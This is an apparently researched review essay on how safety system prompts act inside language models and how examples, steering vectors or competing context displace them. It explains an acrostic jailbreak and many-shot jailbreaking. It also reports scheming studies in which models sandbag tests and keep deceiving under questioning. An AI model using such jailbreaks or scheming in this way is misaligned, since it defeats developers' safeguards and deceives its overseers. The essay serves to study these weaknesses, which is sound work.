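# How safety instructions act on language models, and how easily they are displaced

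## How a prompt reaches a language model, and what is in dispute

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that build products on such models usually guide the model's behaviour with a system prompt, a text that the developer or operator places before the conversation. A safety prompt is a system prompt, or part of one, that instructs the model to avoid harm or refuse certain requests. Many are a line or two long. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, tested one with the wording "Never provide harmful, unethical, or illegal information". The experiments in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) used a longer text, with an instruction to be helpful "while being safe" and a list of the kinds of content to avoid.

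Anyone can write a safety prompt in a minute, without retraining the model. Researchers disagree about what these prompts do inside the model, and how far a developer can rely on them depends partly on the answer.

### From a sentence to a prediction

When a model has the safety prompt "Never give harmful information" and a user asks how to get rust off a bicycle chain, ordinary software joins the two texts into one document before the model computes anything. For chat models, this document follows a fixed layout, called the chat template, which labels each message with a role. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) lists four roles. System messages carry instructions, a persona, tool descriptions and limits on behaviour; user messages carry outside input; assistant messages carry the model's earlier output; and tool messages carry the results of tool calls. Most developers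 use only the first two. In *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts found in software code, 64 per cent of the prompts have two messages, and 96 per cent of those pair a system message with a user message.

Special tokens mark where each message begins and ends. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as reserved vocabulary entries that serve a structural purpose and have no meaning as words. Model families use quite different markers for the same role, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) attributes the differences to the template each developer chose for training. The template of Gemma 2, a Google model, has no system role, so *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* tested it without the safety prompt used for Llama and Qwen. By contrast, *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that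 the software around Dream-7B, which fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right but uses the familiar chat layout, inserts "You are a helpful assistant" by default. In every case the model receives a single sequence. A system message has no separate channel into the network, and any priority it has over the user's words comes from training on documents laid out in this way.

The software next cuts the document into tokens, which are words, fragments of words and special characters. "Never give harmful information" becomes a handful of tokens. Each token is turned into a list of numbers, and the lists pass through a stack of layers. The smallest model that Usama and Chang tested has 28 layers and the largest has 80. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), attention layers move information between token positions, and multi-layer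 perceptrons process the information at each position. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token.

By the last layer, the activation at the end of the document reflects both the safety prompt and the question about rust, because attention has carried information from both to that position. The model converts this activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token and appends it to the document, and the computation runs again for the next. A safety prompt therefore changes the numbers used to compute these probabilities but doesn't block any output outright. For a dangerous question, it may make the opening of a refusal more likely than the opening of an answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that Lindsey and colleagues studied, refusals usually begin "I apologize", and they used the probability of that first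 "I" as a proxy for the initial decision to refuse.

### What the prompt changes and what it leaves alone

Training adjusts a model's weights, the strengths of the connections in its network, and ordinary use leaves them unchanged. A prompt changes only the model's activations. If the developer deletes the safety prompt and sends the bicycle question again, the model computes exactly what it would have computed if the prompt had never existed.

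The model also has no private memory for keeping an instruction. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, passing information from an earlier token to a later one uses up a layer, so a state that forms in the upper layers at one token has few layers left in which to affect much later tokens. They propose that the model instead frequently looks back at the instructions in the prompt and compares them with the progress visible in the text so far. They tested this on a coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, as it wrote a program with several steps. Halfway through one step, they changed what certain attention components retrieved from the task description, and the model switched to writing a different step. The experiment concerned code, not safety, but the limit on carrying a state forward comes from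 the architecture and applies to any instruction.

A safety prompt acts directly on a model only while it is in the context, the text that the model processes. If a conversation grows too long for the context and the software trims or summarises the beginning, the instruction disappears or changes. The prompt can still have an indirect effect, because refusals that the model wrote under its influence may remain in the context and shape later answers.

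It is harder to say how much the prompt changes while it is present. Usama and Chang compared activations with and without 20 different system prompts, across 17 models and 100 questions. In the 14 smaller models, a simple classifier could use the activations at any layer to identify which of five kinds of prompt was present, with an average accuracy of 97.8 per cent against 21 per cent for chance. Yet safety prompts altered the overall pattern of activations past a set threshold in only 7.3 per cent of layers, compared with 50.3 per cent for persona prompts, such as an order to answer as a Shakespearean actor. They conclude that models register a safety instruction without acting on it deeply.

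That claim is somewhat stronger than the measurements support. The questions were about general facts, reasoning and writing, and an instruction to avoid harm should barely change a harmless answer. The similarity measure also responds weakly to small shifts, as the paper itself proves, and a small shift may be enough to cause a refusal.

### Why a model can refuse with no prompt at all

Developers train a model in stages, beginning with pre-training. In this stage, the model predicts the continuation of books, articles, code and web conversations, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This produces a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that predicting a story well requires some model of what its characters believe and want. A persona is such a character that the model can enact. Even a base model can serve as a rough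 assistant if the prompt resembles a dialogue with an assistant. An early method created this resemblance by placing fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

Post-training is a more reliable way to turn the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on further examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. Both methods change the model's weights. Marks and colleagues describe this process as selecting and refining one default persona, the Assistant.

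Models learn to refuse at this stage. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku only a request for an advertisement about cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refused because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product alone. The researchers then traced the connections between features, which are components of the activations that often represent recognisable concepts. Features for particular dangers, active mostly on text like that of pre-training, fed into broader features for harmful requests, active mostly in dialogues between a user and an assistant. These broader features triggered the refusal. When the researchers extracted features using pre-training text alone, they found very few related to refusal. They suggest that pre-training supplies many separate concepts of harm and that later training connects them. Their method gave them satisfying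 insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but the refusal is clear without it. A safety prompt is usually added to a model that already refuses some requests, so measuring the prompt's effect requires a comparison with no prompt.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its training or its prompt forbids. Lindsey and colleagues examined a prompt with instructions to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block", which spell "bomb", and explain how to make one. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses at once when asked directly about bombs. Given this prompt, it assembled the word letter by letter, without any internal representation of the whole word, and began to comply before breaking off at the start of the next sentence. The tendency to refuse was already in the weights, but the input did not trigger it before the model started to answer.

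### Concepts and directions

A latent concept is a learned regularity, such as a task, a trait or a character, that the model can infer from context and act on. For example, a reader who sees "Dear Sir or Madam" at the top of a letter expects stiff phrasing and a "Yours faithfully" at the end, even if the letter never says it is formal. A model trained on many letters continues the text accordingly. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) argues that models learn such concepts in pre-training and that prompts evoke them. In the paper's experiments, a run of answers typical of a personality made the model's next answer more likely to fit that personality.

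An activation is a list of numbers, so it marks a point in a space with many dimensions. A concept direction is a direction in that space along which a concept becomes more or less present. The classic example comes from older work on single words, in which the step from "man" to "woman" ends near "queen" when it starts from "king". Researchers can change a model's behaviour without changing the prompt by adding a step of this kind to the model's activations. The added step is called a steering vector, and researchers often compute it as the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of texts.

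Prompts can also change how strongly a model represents a concept. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in models told to think, or not to think, about something such as aquariums while writing an unrelated sentence. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the representation fell back to its ordinary level by the final layer and had almost no effect on the written words. An instruction can evidently make a concept active inside a model without much affecting what the model writes.

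### Two views and four questions

On one view, a safety prompt only increases the activity of a concept the model has already learned, such as "refusal" or "careful assistant". If so, the prompt is one influence among many, and other text in the context can outweigh it.

The rival view is that the prompt gives the system a goal, and the system chooses and revises how to pursue it as the situation changes. If so, the instruction should guide steps that its author did not foresee.

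Bigelow and colleagues state the first view most clearly. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar view, treating prompts as conditions on how a fixed model interprets its input. Sen Sharma and colleagues provide some evidence for the second view. They found internal encodings of a coding step that form before the step begins and carry over to another programming language. The two views can overlap. Marks and colleagues think of the Assistant as a character with its own goals, and if they are right, a prompt that activates a character may also activate that character's goals. The views still lead to different expectations on four questions.

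- Does a safety prompt improve judgement, or only the readiness to refuse? A system with the goal of avoiding harm should get better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones, whereas a more active concept of refusal would produce more refusals of both. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found across 13 models that system prompts mainly moved readiness. They tested the three frontier models among them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on at most 30 requests per prompt condition.

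- Does it survive competing context? *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that neutral extra instructions can make models refuse harmful requests less often. That is awkward for the second view, because a neutral instruction gives a system no reason to drop a goal. It is not fatal, since people with too many instructions also forget some.

- Does it hold through long tasks? A system that works for hundreds of steps fills its context with its own output and with tool results, and the safety prompt becomes a tiny share of the whole. Sen Sharma and colleagues saw the encoding of a coding step last until the step was complete, but models of the size they studied did not reliably hold to a goal when obstacles stood in the way.

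- Does training produce something different in kind? Post-training might strengthen the same concepts that a prompt activates, or it might build new machinery. Marks and colleagues cite a comparison in which under one per cent of features were specific to the post-trained model, and they note that features of this sort often concern refusal. They are unsure whether all goal-directed behaviour in an AI assistant belongs to the Assistant persona, and they expect that much larger post-training could weaken the case for thinking so.

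The answers may differ between a small chat model and a 2026 agent. Most of the evidence from inside models comes from smaller ones. Bigelow and colleagues ran their main experiments on a model with 8 billion parameters, and Usama and Chang tested models with up to 72 billion and measured a single pass through the network. A current agent calls tools, keeps notes and writes out long chains of reasoning that become part of its context. It can restate "never give harmful information" in its own words, apply it to the case at hand and then act on the restatement, and a single-pass measurement would miss all of this.

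*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent moving through a simple grid towards a target. The agent's activations held a rough map of its own position and the target's, and reasoning shifted them away from this map and towards the choice of the next move. A grid is very different from an office or a code base. But if reasoning changes what an agent represents about its task, a safety prompt that has little influence in one pass could have much more after several pages of reasoning, or lose what little influence it had.

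## The view that an instruction activates a concept the model already has

The first view grew out of research on in-context learning, the ability of a language model to perform a task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will usually continue with "Yellow". Its weights don't change, so it must have learned the colour of corn before it received the prompt. The examples only show that the task is to name the colour. If safety prompts work the same way, "Never give harmful information" only makes some of what the model has already learned more active.

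### Inferring a concept from a prompt

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) express this idea mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Most pre-training documents keep to one subject and one format, so a model must infer the sort of document to predict the next word well. A short biography, for instance, tends to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Xie and colleagues treat the sort of document as a latent concept and argue that examples in a prompt trigger the same inference. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", the 2020 model GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was".

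In simplified notation, with x for the prompt, y for the continuation and c for a concept:

p(y|x) = Σ_c p(y|c) p(c|x)

The probability of a continuation is an average of its probabilities under different concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Curie prompt can only be a list of nationalities or a list of occupations. "Polish" has a probability of 0.9 under the first concept and 0.1 under the second. If the nationality concept has a probability of 0.3, "Polish" gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If the two examples raise the concept's probability to 0.95, "Polish" gets 0.86. The examples make "Polish" more probable by shifting weight to the nationality concept, without adding information about Marie Curie.

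The weights change according to Bayes' rule: a concept's probability after the prompt is proportional to its prior (its probability before the prompt) multiplied by the probability of the prompt under that concept. If each example is half as likely under a rival concept as under the right one, ten examples cut the rival's relative weight by a factor of about a thousand. Xie and colleagues prove that with enough examples, the prediction becomes the one the right concept would give. The proof requires each example to add more information about the concept than the prompt's odd format removes. The format is odd because no real biography jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".

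They also trained small models on artificial text generated from five known concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt, but it stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept. In-context learning also failed when the prompts came from concepts missing from the training text, so in these models a prompt could only select a concept that the training text had contained.

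The account extends fairly easily to safety prompts, which are instructions rather than sets of examples. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) treats following a task description as a form of in-context learning, and notes that even base models respond to some degree to a line such as "Translate English to French". A line about avoiding harm would then be a clue to the kind of text that follows, presumably text in which a careful speaker refuses some requests. A rule unlike anything in the training text is a harder case. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a model can still carry out an unfamiliar task if a plan breaks it into familiar steps, although the errors from each step add up.

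### A prompt compressed into one vector

If a prompt only selects a concept, researchers should be able to discard the prompt and keep the selection. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, did this for simple tasks. They gave a model examples of a task followed by a dummy question, such as "Plum →", and saved the activation at the final arrow in a middle layer. Then they ran the model on "Corn →" without examples and replaced the arrow's activation with the saved one, which they call a task vector. Across 18 tasks and several open models, this kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy achieved with examples. With neither examples nor the vector, the models got only 10 to 20 per cent right.

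The same researchers found that a model usually followed an inserted vector even when the examples in its context showed a different task. When the examples turned verbs into the past tense and the vector came from turning them into "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95 per cent of the time. In two other pairs of tasks, it followed the inserted vector in 77 and 78 per cent of cases.

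In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) traced where such a state comes from. They studied attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer. They first scrambled the answers in the examples so that the task was no longer recognisable, then restored the normal output of one head at a time and measured how much this helped the model recover the correct answer. A few heads, ten in the smallest model, accounted for most of the recovery. A task's function vector is the sum of these heads' average outputs for that task. When the researchers added it to the activations for a question given without examples, average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and from 8.2 to 83.8 per cent in Llama 2 with 70 billion.

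The vector had this effect in early and middle layers but lost most of it in late ones. Todd and colleagues conclude that the vector triggers later computation that performs the task, rather than performing it itself. This is about the most direct evidence for the first view, because a compact signal switches on an ability that the weights already contain. However, the evidence comes from tasks such as naming capitals and opposites, and Hendel and colleagues used only tasks with one-token answers. A model can't follow an instruction like "avoid harm" by looking up a fixed answer for each input, as it could in those tasks.

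### Whether instructions work like examples

Both teams extracted their vectors from examples, but a safety prompt usually contains none. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, repeated the procedure with short written instructions for about 50 simple tasks. In the best models, adding the vector from an instruction raised accuracy on questions given without instructions or examples from below 20 per cent to above 50. But instructions and examples relied on mostly different attention heads. Of the 20 most influential heads for each kind of prompt, the two shared seven in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and four in one with 8 billion.

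By contrast, the later study *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions and examples shared, on average, 73 per cent of the heads that name the task. The output of these heads, translated into vocabulary, gives words such as "cities" and "towns" for a question about a capital, or "opposite" for antonyms. The two results are compatible, because Davidson and colleagues ranked heads by their effect on the answer, while Yang and colleagues chose them by what they encode. The heads that name the task account for between 10 and 90 per cent of performance, depending on the task, so instructions and examples may also rely on many separate components. They seem to activate partly the same concept through partly different mechanisms.

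Post-training seems to build much of the link between an instruction and the concept it activates. Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors worked better in post-trained models than in base models. Inserting a post-trained model's vector into the corresponding base model raised accuracy almost to the post-trained level in three of the base models. Those base models could evidently do the tasks already but lacked a good way to activate that ability from a written instruction. Safety prompts may depend on post-training in the same way, even if the model learned the concept of harm earlier.

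Yang and colleagues also tested prompts in which two concepts compete. They gave a model the pairs "Siri: Apple" and "Hwasong-6: North Korea" and asked it to complete "Bluesmobile". The second pair is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's maker and its country. The model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Prompts of this kind activated fewer of the "producer" heads, and activated them more weakly, while the "country" heads became more active. In other failures, the right heads were too weak, and artificially strengthening them corrected some of the wrong answers. On the first view, a safety prompt should likewise fail when it activates its concept too weakly or when a competing concept is strongly active.

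The concept may not stay active for the whole conversation, though. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that task and function vectors tend to be effective only at key tokens, such as the colon just before the answer. In its experiments, function vectors also failed to transfer tasks in Gemma 3, a newer family of models from Google. A safety instruction could likewise have most of its effect at the point where a refusal would start, and very little elsewhere.

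### A formula for the switch

None of these experiments measures how much competing text it takes to displace a concept. Bigelow and colleagues supply a formula for that. They consider one concept, such as a psychopathic persona, and its complement, meaning any behaviour that doesn't fit it. They work with log odds, the logarithm of the probability of the concept divided by the probability of its complement. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance, +2 means about 88 per cent and −2 about 12 per cent. In general the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−L)), where L stands for the log odds, and it traces an S-shaped curve as L grows. The formula for L is:

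L = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

The number b is the log odds before the model has seen any examples. It is strongly negative for a persona that post-training has suppressed.

N is the number of examples in the prompt that display the concept, and γ sets how much they count. Earlier work had found that the evidence follows a power law, growing more slowly than in proportion to N, so the formula uses the exponent α to discount later examples. With α at 0.5, four times as many examples provide twice the evidence.

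The remaining term covers steering, where m is the strength of the steering vector and a is the model's sensitivity to it. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a model represents concepts along nearly perpendicular directions. A step along one of them then shifts the log odds of its concept by the same amount whatever the input is. In Bayesian terms steering changes the prior and examples add evidence, and the two effects simply add up. (An intermediate formula in the paper has its signs reversed, so that examples would make the persona less likely. The version here is the paper's final one.)

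For the main test, Bigelow and colleagues used five sets of 1,000 questions each, covering psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Every question asks whether a statement is something the model would say. Half of the persona's answers are "Yes" and half are "No", so a model cannot match the persona by always agreeing. The prompts contained up to 128 questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. The researchers varied the number of examples and the steering strength together, and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random prompts for each combination.

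In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the probability rose with the number of examples along the predicted S-shaped curve. Steering towards the persona moved the curve to the left, so fewer examples were enough, and steering away moved it to the right. Predictions for steering strengths left out of the fitting correlated with the measured probabilities at r = 0.98. The formula also predicts the crossover, the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than its complement, with a correlation of 0.97. Near the crossover, a slightly longer prompt or slightly stronger steering can change the behaviour abruptly.

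These numbers are impressive, but the left-out data were a narrow test. Bigelow and colleagues fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, then predicted results at a few left-out steering strengths that lay among or just beyond the ones they had used. They did not predict how a new persona would behave. Much of the data also lies on long plateaus where the model has already adopted the persona, and a curve with the right general shape will fit those easily.

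The pattern recurs in other models and tasks. The correlation was 0.98 in Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters and 0.97 in Gemma 2 with 9 billion, although it was only 0.91 for the crossover in Qwen. It was 0.96 for a task with swapped labels, in which the model had to learn, for instance, to give good financial news a different label, and 0.87 for traits that models already favour, such as an interest in science. In Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters it was again 0.98, and this larger model took on the personas after only a few examples.

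### Sixteen examples or thirty-six

For example, under the formula, an unwanted persona with b = −4, γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering would have log odds of −4 + √N, where N is the number of examples. The log odds reach zero at 16 examples, and beyond that the unwanted persona is more likely. A safety prompt that lowers b by 2 would change the log odds to −6 + √N and move the crossover to 36 examples.

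| Examples of the unwanted behaviour | Chance of the behaviour without the safety prompt | Chance with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 12% | 1.8% |
| 16 | 50% | 12% |
| 36 | 88% | 50% |
| 64 | 98% | 88% |

The prompt helps a lot in the upper rows. At 16 examples, it lowers an even chance to about one in eight. But the prompt contributes a fixed amount, while the effect of the examples grows as more are added, so the prompt only delays the switch. This is how the formula explains many-shot jailbreaking, an attack that fills the context with examples of forbidden behaviour.

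The numbers are only an illustration. Bigelow and colleagues tested examples and steering vectors, not safety prompts, and nobody has measured a safety prompt's effect on b. In their terms, a safety prompt counts as evidence rather than as part of the prior, because it is text in the context. This doesn't change the arithmetic, since evidence and the prior are both added to the same log odds. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which builds on their account, likewise treats a prompt as adding evidence and steering as shifting the prior.

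It matters much more whether the prompt's contribution stays fixed as examples accumulate. Tong and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this. In their analysis, a single instruction contributes a factor that doesn't depend on the number of examples, while the evidence from the examples keeps growing. Repeating the instruction adds nothing in this analysis, because the copies are not independent evidence. The result follows from assumptions about how prompts are generated. In one of the paper's experiments, the examples given to Qwen3, a model with 235 billion parameters, put a multiplication sign between numbers but always gave their sum as the answer. The model's answers were unstable at first and settled as the examples made it clear that the sign meant addition. The examples overcame the misleading symbol, but such a symbol is a much weaker obstacle than an explicit prohibition.

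A safety prompt could also change γ, the weight of the examples, by telling the model how to read them, as in "The dialogues below show a character you must not imitate." Halving γ in the calculation above, with b still at −4, would put the crossover at 64 examples, and reducing γ to zero would prevent it entirely. Whether safety prompts ever work this way is an open empirical question, and the conclusion that they can only delay a switch depends on the answer.

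Even a fixed contribution can be enough in practice. With these constants, a prompt that lowered b by 8 would move the crossover to 144 examples, more than the longest prompt in the experiments contained. But if a more capable model gives each example twice the weight, the crossovers fall from 16 and 36 examples to 4 and 9. The 70-billion-parameter model's quick switch makes this a real worry, because the skill at reading context that makes a model useful may also make its instructions easier to displace.

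### Where the formula stops working

Steering fits the formula only within limits. Beyond a certain strength, which differs from persona to persona, the models' answers moved towards chance, even after many examples. Steering worked well in only one or a few layers, and in some models, including Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, it had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the concept in some other form or not at all, or that the method for building the vectors may have missed it.

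The formula also handles only one concept at a time and treats it as either present or absent. *Stories in Space* (2026), which tracks several concepts as a model reads a story, found that steering towards sadness also shifted the model towards anger. The directions are evidently less independent than the derivation assumes. A safety prompt involves at least harm, caution, obedience and helpfulness, and changing one may well change the others.

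Bigelow and colleagues note that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits the raw data. If the model switched abruptly on each prompt, after five examples on some and fifty on others, the average would still be a smooth curve. In their small artificial setting, Xie and colleagues saw accuracy differ by 10 to 40 per cent depending on the order of the same four examples. An attacker needs only one prompt on which the model switches early, so the average crossover is a poor guide to the worst case.

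### Whether "belief" explains anything

Bigelow and colleagues call the probability of a concept the model's belief in it. They never measure this belief separately from behaviour, because their formula sets the probability of the persona equal to the probability of the persona's answer. A high belief in the psychopathic persona therefore doesn't explain why a model answered like a psychopath. The constants don't explain it either, because researchers have to fit them to the behaviour first. A developer can't use the theory to predict how far a given safety prompt will lower b.

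The formula is more than a redescription because it rules out some results, such as steering having a larger effect after many examples than after few, or changing how fast the model learns from them. To a good approximation, neither happened. But any system that adds up influences and passes the sum through an S-shaped function would give the same result, whether or not it has beliefs.

Explaining how an instruction activates a concept requires an internal quantity that researchers can read and change independently of the answer. Yang and colleagues offer a candidate in the attention heads that identify a task. These heads grow in number and strength as examples accumulate, and artificially strengthening them changes the answer. They suggest that this may be how a model accumulates evidence, though for simple tasks and not for character traits. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State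 Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses a stricter test, on artificial sequences with a known hidden state. The experiment overwrites the model's internal estimate of that state at one layer, then checks whether later layers carry the predictions that the new estimate implies. A comparable test for safety would change a model's estimate of "this is a conversation in which the assistant refuses" and track the effects through the network. If they matched the effects of a real safety prompt, the test would provide a mechanism for the view that an instruction activates a concept the model already has.

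The persona experiments cannot distinguish between the two views. The model answers "Yes" or "No" to a questionnaire, so it has nothing to achieve, meets no obstacles and never has to change its approach. A system with a goal could therefore produce the same curves.

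## The view that an instruction gives the system a goal

The rival view starts from longer tasks, in which a system has to decide what to do next. Suppose a company uses an agent to answer customers' letters, with the safety prompt "Never expose private data". Partway through, the agent discovers that anyone on the internet can open the folder where it saves its drafts. Nobody has made a harmful request, so there is nothing to refuse. If the agent moves the drafts to a private folder, or blacks out the names in them because it lacks permission to move the drafts, the instruction has led to steps that its author never mentioned. The natural explanation is that the agent is trying to protect the data.

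### What would count as a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Someone who plays chess against a computer can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win, without knowing anything about its program. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes interpretationism, the theory built on this idea. Under this theory, a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough that beliefs and desires explain it best, and its internal states don't directly matter.

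This may be too generous, since Dennett allows that we can take the same stance towards a thermostat, which "wants" the room to be at 65 degrees. Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds the condition that a goal must unify varied behaviours. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and the goal of finding food shows what these behaviours have in common, which a purely physiological description would not. A single switch explains everything a thermostat does, so saying that it wants something adds nothing to the explanation.

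Functionalist accounts of desire make a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Desire* (2009) describes the action-based theory as the most widely held. In its simplest form, to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. Critics object that a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. Proponents usually revise the theory so that a person with a desire is disposed to take whatever actions she believes are likely to bring about its object. A model that writes "I can't help with that" whenever certain words appear is closer to the stuttering case. A model with the goal of preventing harm would do whatever seemed likely to prevent it, which would sometimes mean giving a detailed answer.

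The repaired version still counts some things as goals that aren't, as Dennis Stampe's example of a nervous tennis player shows. She believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault, and the thought makes her serve that way, although she doesn't want to double-fault. So a model may represent an outcome, and the representation may affect its behaviour, without the outcome being its goal.

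We can also recognise a system's goals by how it responds when something goes wrong. *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* (2022) gives the example of a robot that finds a door it cannot open. If the robot has a goal on the other side, we expect it to learn a new skill, make a tool, ask someone for help or change its plan. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) takes another sign from psychology, the ability to focus on relevant information and ignore distractions.

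On this view, a safety prompt gives a system a goal if the system represents the intended outcome, chooses actions because they lead to it, finds other actions when the first ones fail, and keeps pursuing that outcome despite distraction.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main example is a mouse in a maze. The mouse may want a particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and the same behaviour fits all of these goals. In a maze without cheese, a mouse that wanders at random does just as well as one that is searching. An instruction to avoid harm has both problems. Avoiding harm, avoiding blame and avoiding phrases that sound harmful lead to the same behaviour most of the time, and when a user asks about a rusty bicycle chain, almost any answer serves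 all three goals.

*Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) quotes Dennett's reply to the charge that goals exist only in the mind of the observer. He imagined Martians who could predict everything people do from physics alone. They would not need the intentional stance, but without it they would miss real patterns in human behaviour. Competing descriptions of a model's goal are also less of a problem in practice than in principle. Researchers can compare two candidates, such as preventing harm and refusing, in a situation where they lead to different actions, without having to find the one correct description.

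### Prompted objectives that drive planning

The best-known experiments of this kind are the in-context scheming tests that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, ran in 2024. In-context scheming means that a model covertly pursues a goal it takes from its prompt or situation, for instance by deliberately doing badly on a test. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all did this, and o1 kept up its deception in 85 per cent of follow-up questions. *Institutional AI* treats this persistence as a sign of strategy, because a momentary error would not survive repeated questioning. That is reasonable, but a model merely playing the part of a liar would also keep lying.

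*SchemeArena* (2026) varies goals, strategic hints and oversight separately. Explicit goals alone produced substantial scheming. Adding even a light strategic hint raised the rate to 99 per cent in two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, while o1 and o4-mini responded much more to detailed hints. The Qwen models schemed at nearly the same rate under every form of oversight, which is hard to reconcile with the view that they were pursuing a goal. A system that hides its conduct to achieve something should act differently depending on who can see it. The hint seems instead to have triggered a pattern of behaviour the models had already learned. The closed models did react to oversight, but monitoring only their actions slightly increased their scheming, which is odd if they were trying to avoid detection.

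A model may also fail at a task because it lacks the skill, which says nothing about its goals. Everitt and colleagues therefore compare what a model achieves with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities:

GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

R is the model's average result, R₀ is the result of acting at random, and R* is the predicted result with full use of its abilities. In an invented example, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Random choices give 15 centimetres, and full use of the model's skill at measuring blocks is predicted to give 18. If its towers average 17 centimetres, its goal-directedness is 2/3.

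To estimate R*, the researchers tested each model on the separate parts of a task, such as measuring a single block. Most models fell short of 1 on some tasks, even with five blocks or fewer. They measured carefully when measuring was the whole job, but often took too few measurements when it was only the first step of a larger one. Motivational prompts helped only somewhat. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. These models date from early 2025, and the study excluded reasoning models because they kept inventing the environment's replies.

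Arghal and colleagues tested a reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B, in the grid experiment described earlier. In one version, a locked door blocked the way to the target, and the agent had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. This is good evidence that the agent chose a means to an end, because the key was worth nothing in itself. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards it. In a third version, two routes were equally short, and one had a useless key on it. The agent collected the key in 67 per cent of runs and reached the target in 71 per cent, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key.

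Arghal and colleagues suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicted with an association from training, where keys in games usually mean progress. If they are right, both views describe part of what happened, since the agent planned around the prompt's goal but a familiar concept led it away from that goal. A system can evidently represent the right goal and still fail to stick to it. Some models in *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) also seemed to know the correct goal without being able to pursue it.

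### Rereading the instruction

The case that an instruction gives the system a goal is stronger for reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they act. Written reasoning gets around the limit, described earlier, on how far a transformer can carry an internal state through a text. When the model reaches a conclusion in its top layers, it can write that conclusion into the context and process the words from the bottom layer up at every later step.

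The agent with the open folder could quote its instruction, "Never expose private data", note that strangers can open the folder, and conclude that leaving the drafts there would expose private data. It might then try to move them, read the error message, return to the instruction and decide to black out the names. The instruction stays in the context word for word, so the agent can check each new plan against it. In this respect the context is better than human memory, because people who try to keep a rule in mind often remember a vaguer version of it.

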